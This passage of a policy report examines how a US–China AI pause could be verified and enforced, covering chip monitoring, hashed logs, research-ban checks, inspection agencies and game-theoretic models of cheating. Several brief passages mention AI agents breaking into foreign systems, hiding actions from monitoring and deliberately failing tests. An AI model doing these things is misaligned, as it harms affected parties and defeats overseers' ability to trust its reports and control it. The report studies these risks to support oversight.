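Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Plan A's figures are at the low end. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The technology would take one to two years to develop, according to the summary of Plan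 A. These estimates come from people who want the system built, and nobody has yet tested such a system at full scale against someone determined to cheat.

Chips that reported on their own work would be more convenient, but a government would have to trust a chip that its rival owned, and perhaps made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya's design avoids the problem by letting each side rely on its own computers, so both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy a signal.

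None of this helps against hidden chips, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves entirely outside its scope.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector with enough access to detect cheating would probably also see information worth stealing, because a frontier data centre holds model weights, training methods and customers' private messages. Scher and colleagues list leaks through verification among the drawbacks of the agreement they propose.

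Model weights are easier to protect from a leaking monitoring device than training methods, because they contain far more data. Suppose a device secretly leaked 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, but leaking a two-page description of a new training method would take less than a minute.

In Cankaya's design, the owner gets a copy of every signal that the inspectors' devices send out and can check that it contains only the agreed hashes. The owner's equipment also retransmits each signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing. Inspectors would work in mixed teams and watch one another. In the longer term, the sealed room could be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement such as "this output came from an approved model" is true without revealing anything else. Producing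 a proof currently takes far more computing than the computation it verifies, so inspectors could request proofs only for tiny samples.

Plan A would instead make companies publish their research, which would remove many of their secrets and make inspection easier. But a company whose advantage lies in its methods would lose more from publication than from a well-designed inspection.

### Checking a ban on research

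A banned experiment can require very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size in the world.

Researchers need more chips to find out whether an idea works at scale, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors who review the code for every large training run can therefore look for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret team could still invent a method on eight chips, but it could not use that method in a monitored data centre without revealing it to inspectors.

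Scher lists 28 possible measures. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI developers, and five at the use of declared chips. The other three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. He says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, leaders' public warnings may discourage cheating without revealing it.

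He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lie detectors are unreliable, though a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

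Insiders can take years to reveal a violation. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected 14 years after the ban on such weapons took effect, and thousands of people had worked on the programme by then. A secret AI project could be much smaller, particularly once AI systems can do most of the research. If a handful of people supervised thousands of AI agents, there would be few potential whistleblowers.

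Declared organisations would be easier to watch. Foreign auditors could work there full time, as US regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read all of an organisation's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, although inspectors would have to make sure the system had access to all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different departments regularly sign a statement that no banned work is under way. This would do little against a skilled cheat, but it would force a dishonest manager to involve more people.

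Scher expects that making the research illegal would by itself cut effort on it to 1–10% of the earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it would not apply to a government that broke its own ban.

These measures could also harm innocent people. The draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an international body monitor the employment and whereabouts of researchers who had worked on banned topics or now worked on related ones. Code reviews and whistleblower rewards are less open to political abuse, so the parties should start with them. But a secret state-run project would have a good chance of surviving if the parties used only these. Scher is also unsure how well countries could verify a research ban.

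### Authenticating incident reports and test results

Hashes could also make incident reports harder to falsify. Under a treaty, each developer could hash its agents' activity records every hour and send the hashes to its national contact point. If an agent later broke into a foreign computer, the victim's government could ask for the records from that hour and check them against the hash to see whether the developer had rewritten them after learning of the break-in.

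A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the records after they were hashed. The records could still be incomplete if agents had hidden some of their actions from monitoring, so governments would need to compare the developer's records with the victim's. In the Medicare case, for example, Australian officials could have compared the portal's logs with OpenAI's account.

Evaluators need to be able to prove which model they tested. One sample rule in Cankaya's draft would have developers submit hashes of their models during and after training, and of the harness that runs them. Evaluators could then publish the hashes with the score. An inspector who later visited a data centre could check that the company was using the same model, and a second institute could repeat part of the test. Hashing the harness would have prevented the confusion over Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, because each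 score would have been published with a different hash.

None of this would show that a score was correct. A model that deliberately failed a test would produce an authentic but misleading result.

### Who would inspect

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, begin with evaluations, and later audit data centres. Countries would have a strong reason to accept it, because only those with certified national rules could import advanced chips. The MIRI draft also provides for an international agency, but under Plan A each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would check.

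The IAEA's history supports the idea of a similar agency for AI but also shows its limits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency was regularly checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. An AI agency would need similarly wide access from the start, along with the right to use tips from whistleblowers and intelligence from member states.

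National AI institutes already have staff who understand frontier models, but rival governments would doubt their verdicts on their own countries' companies. Rivals could instead inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some types of missile, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah, so each government had evidence from its own people. Mutual inspection would suit the United States and China, which have most to fear from each other and can afford the staff. Smaller countries could not send teams everywhere, so an agency should inspect on their behalf and share its findings with all parties. The agency could begin with civilian data centres while the two large powers negotiated separate rules for military ones.

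### What could follow a breach

A treaty should match the response to the strength of the evidence. The table shows one possible scheme, which no government has adopted.

| What inspectors find | First response | If the party does not resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One hash or output that does not match | Joint technical inquiry | More samples and an inspection |
| Missing chips | A deadline of days to account for them | Search of suspected sites; no new chip deliveries |
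| Refusal of an inspection | No new chip deliveries | Trade and financial sanctions |
| A confirmed hidden training run | Supervised shutdown of the site | Wider sanctions; disabling or destruction of chips |

Stopping chip deliveries is the most practical penalty, as long as the few countries that make the chips cooperate. It hurts a country that depends on imports much more than one with its own chip factories.

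Under Plan A, chips would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Until that software is ready, the chips would have cruder kill switches. A halt would be fast and would not require a vote. But it would work only on declared chips, so it could punish a country for running a hidden project without stopping the project itself. By then hospitals and banks might depend on the same data centres, and each government would fear that the other might use the switch in an unrelated dispute, or that a hacker might trigger it. A safer rule would let either side alone order a 48-hour halt, and require an expert panel to confirm the breach before the halt could be extended.

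Scher's 2025 proposal includes destroying a violator's infrastructure as a last resort. Attacking a nuclear power's infrastructure could start a war that would do more harm than many violations, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker states.

Referring a breach to the UN Security Council would probably be too slow, and the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. The IAEA reported North Korea to the council in February 2003, but the council did not impose sanctions over the country's nuclear programme until October 2006, days after North Korea tested a bomb. A hidden project that connected 3 million chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1, in four days. The parties would have to respond when chips went missing, because the model might already exist by the time they had proof of training.

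## Whether rival states would agree and comply

Good inspections would not by themselves persuade the United States or China to sign a treaty, or to keep to it. Each government would have to expect more from restraint than from racing, both on the day it signed and throughout the pause. The case for a mutual pause has five premises:

1. The danger is shared, so an accident in one country can harm the other.
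2. A race makes the danger greater.
3. Each side would notice a breach in time to respond.
4. Each side gains more from mutual restraint than from a breakout.
5. Each government can make its own companies obey.

### A shared danger, and a race that adds to it

Researchers in the United States and China agree about the dangers of AI more than their governments do. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which scientists from both countries agreed on five red lines, including AI that copies itself without human control and AI that helps develop weapons. Li argues that a faulty system built in San Francisco endangers people in Shanghai, and vice versa.

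In September, President Trump said of the warnings about AI, "The whole thing is a hoax," according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A government that believes this has no reason to give anything up for protection from the danger. Xi Jinping speaks about the danger more readily, and has said that states should "ensure that AI is always under human control". But Chinese officials and experts use "loss of control" in several senses, so states may agree on the phrase without agreeing on what the danger is.

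The two governments could agree out of different fears. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive US think tank, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a model than about a Chinese company doing so. That is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but the Medicare breach showed that an American AI agent can enter a foreign government's systems without anyone intending it.

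The second premise is harder to assess because nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe. The economist Li Gan has built a mathematical model of a pause and, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), applies it to an invented example. In that example, the chance of a catastrophe before AI surpasses human scientists in every field is 80% if two countries race, and 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety research. These percentages follow largely from judgements Gan borrowed from the AI Futures Project, which already considers a race very dangerous.

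An opponent could reply that slowing down lets a less careful rival catch up. The model supports this when only the leading country slows down. In one case, the leader limits its own monthly risk, which cuts the chance that its programme causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower catches up late in the process, when AI models are most dangerous.

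A mutual pause avoids that problem but may only postpone the danger. After a 24-month mutual pause, the risk is 7% if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI, but 79% if the other country's programme has to run its full course. The second premise depends heavily on what happens after the pause, so a treaty should also include rules for the restart.

### The leader, the follower and the response window

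Gan treats the third and fourth premises together, because a country that discovers a breach also needs time to do something about it.

In his example, the leader has the most capable AI and the follower is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge developed in the leading country. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, since there is less left to learn. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. When the other quantities stay constant, the catch-up time is

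*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research.

While both countries comply with a pause, *G* stays the same. But they keep installing chips, so *a*, the speed at which the follower could do research if it broke the agreement, keeps rising. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After 24 months, a secret programme would have 16 times the starting compute and do research four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

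The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. This window shrinks as the pause goes on, even though the leader appears as far ahead as ever. Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme. They would discover one that began on the first day of the pause in time for the leader to respond, but a follower that began cheating a year later would overtake the leader before inspectors found out.

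### What each side gains from cheating

Gan gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspections, a country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get from a mutual pause.

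Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. If a country notices its rival's breach in time, it restarts its own programme, and the rival gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* reaches about 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying.

In this example, a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Verification therefore would not have to catch every violation, which critics often point out no system would do. But a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68% of the time. A cautious government might insist on a 90% chance of discovery, which would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

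The cost of monitoring also limits how long the agreement can last. As the window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of discovering a violation. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after this cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
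|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The cost of the inspections the countries need reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months, a length Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

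This date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause in the example is so close to its end that a state that cheated could not catch up before the leader restarted. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date is earlier, at month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors can verify this, the date is later, at month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more.

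Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a follower could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Cheaper inspections therefore become more valuable as China's computing capacity approaches America's.

### What the model can support

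Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost himself, and says that no evidence guides some of these choices. The dates are therefore illustrative and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that, all else equal, growing compute makes a pause harder to police.

The model also does not predict that countries would choose to cooperate, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone. A treaty would have to change those expectations as well as the payoffs.

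An agreement to pause works best when governments are frightened of a race but would still resume it if a rival cheated. When Gan uses the higher risks from his simulation of the race, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would stay paused even if it caught its rival cheating. The rival would know this and have no reason to fear being caught. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, cooperation ends almost immediately, because a pause achieves too little to justify the monitoring.

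Gan also assumes that the decisive moment is when the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. In his example, a follower that cheated from the start would still finish second, because the leader would restart on schedule and regain its lead. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain much less from cheating.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, has a five-year pause, more than three times Gan's limit of 18.9 months. Extending his calculation gives a limit of about three years if monitoring costs half as much. It also gives a catch-up time of only about one month by the end of a five-year pause.

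The two pauses differ in important ways, though. Plan A would hold the United States and China to the same capability ceiling, so neither would have a lead to protect it. Gan finds that two countries with equal capability and compute can sustain cooperation for 12.4 months if a breakout needs a 12-month lead to be decisive, but not at all if a six-month lead is enough. On the other hand, a cheating country in his model secretly continues its normal research programme, while Plan A's chip tracking and kill switches are meant to leave a cheat with much less compute.

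A simpler remedy would be to limit the number of new chips during a pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, Gan's date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9, so slower growth should delay it. Hospitals and businesses would have less computing power for permitted AI, but governments would have more time to respond to a breach.

A short pause is much easier to protect against cheating. If it ends before the follower could catch up, the leader will stay ahead even if the follower secretly advances and nobody notices. The follower would still need some protection, since the leader could extend its lead by advancing secretly.

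### Whether governments can bind their own companies

The US and Chinese governments have both shown that they can stop a company from releasing a model. The United States forced Anthropic to suspend two models and had OpenAI restrict the release of another. The Center for American Progress calls the system that grew out of these decisions "secret, de facto licensing". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) points out that China already requires registration and testing of models.

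This is good evidence that governments can control what companies sell, but weaker evidence that they can control training and internal use, which a serious pause would have to cover. American restrictions that depend on the president can also disappear quickly. Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025, and China would have to consider what Trump's successor might do in January 2029.

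In a September post, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, argued that the United States should prove that its rules work against its own companies before asking China to restrict models, and suggested that outside auditors check them. The Center for American Progress replies that this condition is mostly met, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. This overstates the case because a state investigation and a future state law do not amount to national control, and a foreign government cannot check a federal framework that Washington keeps secret. An act of Congress with public rules would be more convincing.

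China would have a different difficulty, because many of its leading companies publish their models' weights and Xi has made openness central to the country's AI strategy. Beijing could probably forbid the publication of a dangerous model, but that would restrict the products it uses to compete with the United States abroad.

### Where the parties stood in December 2026

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September. This leaves open what the United States would do if China agreed. At the United Nations that month, Trump objected more broadly, rejecting any international scheme to govern AI. In November he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added, "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes both remarks).

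In Gan's example, Bessent's claim is wrong for the first year. The leader could pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower caught up, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, almost as low as with a mutual pause of the same length. But the leader would then have lost its entire lead, which helps to explain why no American official has offered to do this.

The Chinese government also objects to the calls for a slowdown. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's support for tighter export controls gives that charge some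 basis.

China seems more open to limits on particular dangers. In its post, CCTV called for talks that distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and raised the idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. A broadcaster's post does not commit the government, but observers widely took this one as a signal of China's conditions for talks. The post suggests that a joint list of dangerous abilities would be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown.

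Other governments have asked for more than either rival has accepted. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

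Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the appeal a few days after warning against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)).

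Some supporters want middle powers to use their markets as leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members jointly open their markets only to AI companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their argument, reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal by late October. LaForge and Orr want these countries to agree on red lines around the time of the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

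A group of countries could use access to their markets as leverage, because AI companies need foreign customers to pay for their data centres. The group could make testing a normal condition of sale without American or Chinese consent. This would do less to stop dangerous training, since a company could build a model and use it only at home. If a company refused to comply, members would also have to deny their own businesses the best models, and any member that dropped the requirement would gain customers and investment.

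Advocates of a ban consider this too slow. Aguirre (2026) wrote *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrollable AI. He wants every country to license AI systems before both development and release, and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wants to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence".

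Most of Aguirre's measures would begin as national laws. That makes them quicker to adopt than a treaty, but if only the leading country passed a ban, its rivals would be free to catch up.

### Safety in parallel, without a treaty

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks a binding agreement "with real teeth" is probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI, whatever the other does, because doing so serves its national security. Officials and researchers from both countries would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods.

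Sheehan's approach avoids several problems that might prevent a treaty. It does not require inspectors or trust. American officials do not have to trust Chinese officials' claims to take a danger seriously, because a technical discussion will often show whether the Chinese officials understand the problem and have tried to solve it. Without such contact, each side is likely to assume that the other has abandoned safety, which gives it a reason to race. The approach would also work if the two governments disagreed about how dangerous AI is, because each could act on its own assessment.

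Sharing methods can also help a rival build better models, but Sheehan thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. That is sensible for preventing accidents, though both percentages would be very hard to measure for any real technique.

Research cooperation between the United States and China has depended much less on the politics of the moment than official cooperation has. Li's essay in China Focus describes how the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since 2019, through a pandemic and a trade war, and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. But Li also finds that this research rarely reaches policymakers, and that no procedure exists for incorporating the glossary into American technical standards.

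Parallel measures would probably do least to address the race itself. Each government would readily adopt a safety measure that required little sacrifice, but it would hesitate over one that set it back by months, because it could not count on its rival to do the same. Treaties are meant to solve this problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. That would be difficult if they had not already built the means to verify compliance with a stronger agreement.

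He also opposes loosening export controls on chips in return for more safety measures from China, arguing that safety work done as a half-hearted concession will fail. This is convincing for research, where the quality of the effort matters and outsiders cannot easily judge it. It is less convincing for a limit on large training runs, because inspectors could check compliance whatever China's motive for accepting the limit. Chip supplies may be the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for a pause, so excluding them would make an already difficult negotiation harder.

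### Which duties could come first

The three duties ask very different things of a government.

| Duty | What a government gives up | Main opponents at home | Cost if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Some secrecy and reputation | Companies worried about lawsuits; security agencies | The rival learns of a weakness and reveals none of its own |
| Test by shared methods | Some control over when companies release models, and some information about what they can do | Companies worried about delays and trade secrets | The rival releases models sooner or hides their abilities |
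| Pause | Revenue, technological progress and perhaps military advantage | Companies, investors and armed forces | The rival may take the lead |

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for incident alerts, and Bessent expects them to exchange testing methods too, The Straits Times reported. Neither government has accepted a pause.

Supporters of starting with reporting and testing expect these duties to lead to a pause, and there are practical reasons to think they could. A treaty cannot require a pause above a certain level of danger until the parties agree on how to measure that danger. Honest reports about small incidents would give each government evidence of how the other behaves. Inspectors and evaluators would learn to do their work more cheaply, and in Gan's model the monitoring cost can determine whether an agreement is possible. The ozone treaties developed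 in a similar way, from general cooperation to strict limits.

Governments could also use reporting and testing in place of a pause, to appear to have dealt with the problem. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, reduced fallout but did not end the arms race. The September appeal came nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown but does not directly suggest one, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A test can even make a dangerous model easier to release, because the company can say it followed the procedure.

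For practical reasons, a pause requires reporting and testing, but these would lead to a pause only if the agreement attached consequences to the results. The September appeal would have states meet when a model crossed a threshold, which goes beyond exchanging information. But if the meeting had no power to make decisions, a company could keep training the model while ministers met.

A treaty could introduce the duties in this order:

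1. Governments report incidents that cross borders, then near misses, and meet regularly to review them.
2. Their institutes test the same published models, then get access to unreleased ones.
3. A dangerous test result automatically delays a model's release and its use inside the company for a few weeks while other evaluators repeat the test.
4. A confirmed result stops further training of comparable models for several months, and the parties limit new chips during that time.
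5. The parties extend the pause only if their monitoring can still detect a breach in time for them to respond.

The short delay in step 3 matters most because it would give governments practice at stopping together when little is at stake. It would also be too brief for a rival six months behind to catch up. The longer pause should wait until inspections work, but not indefinitely, since the American lead may shrink in the meantime and leave both sides with less time to respond to a breach.

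The treaty could set a date for each step and require the parties to vote publicly before postponing it, so that the agreement does not stop at the easiest duties. A government that opposes any pause might then refuse to sign. Negotiators could keep that government in the reporting and testing system by moving the last two steps into an optional protocol. But if that government were the United States or China, the protocol would not bind one of the two countries whose restraint matters most.
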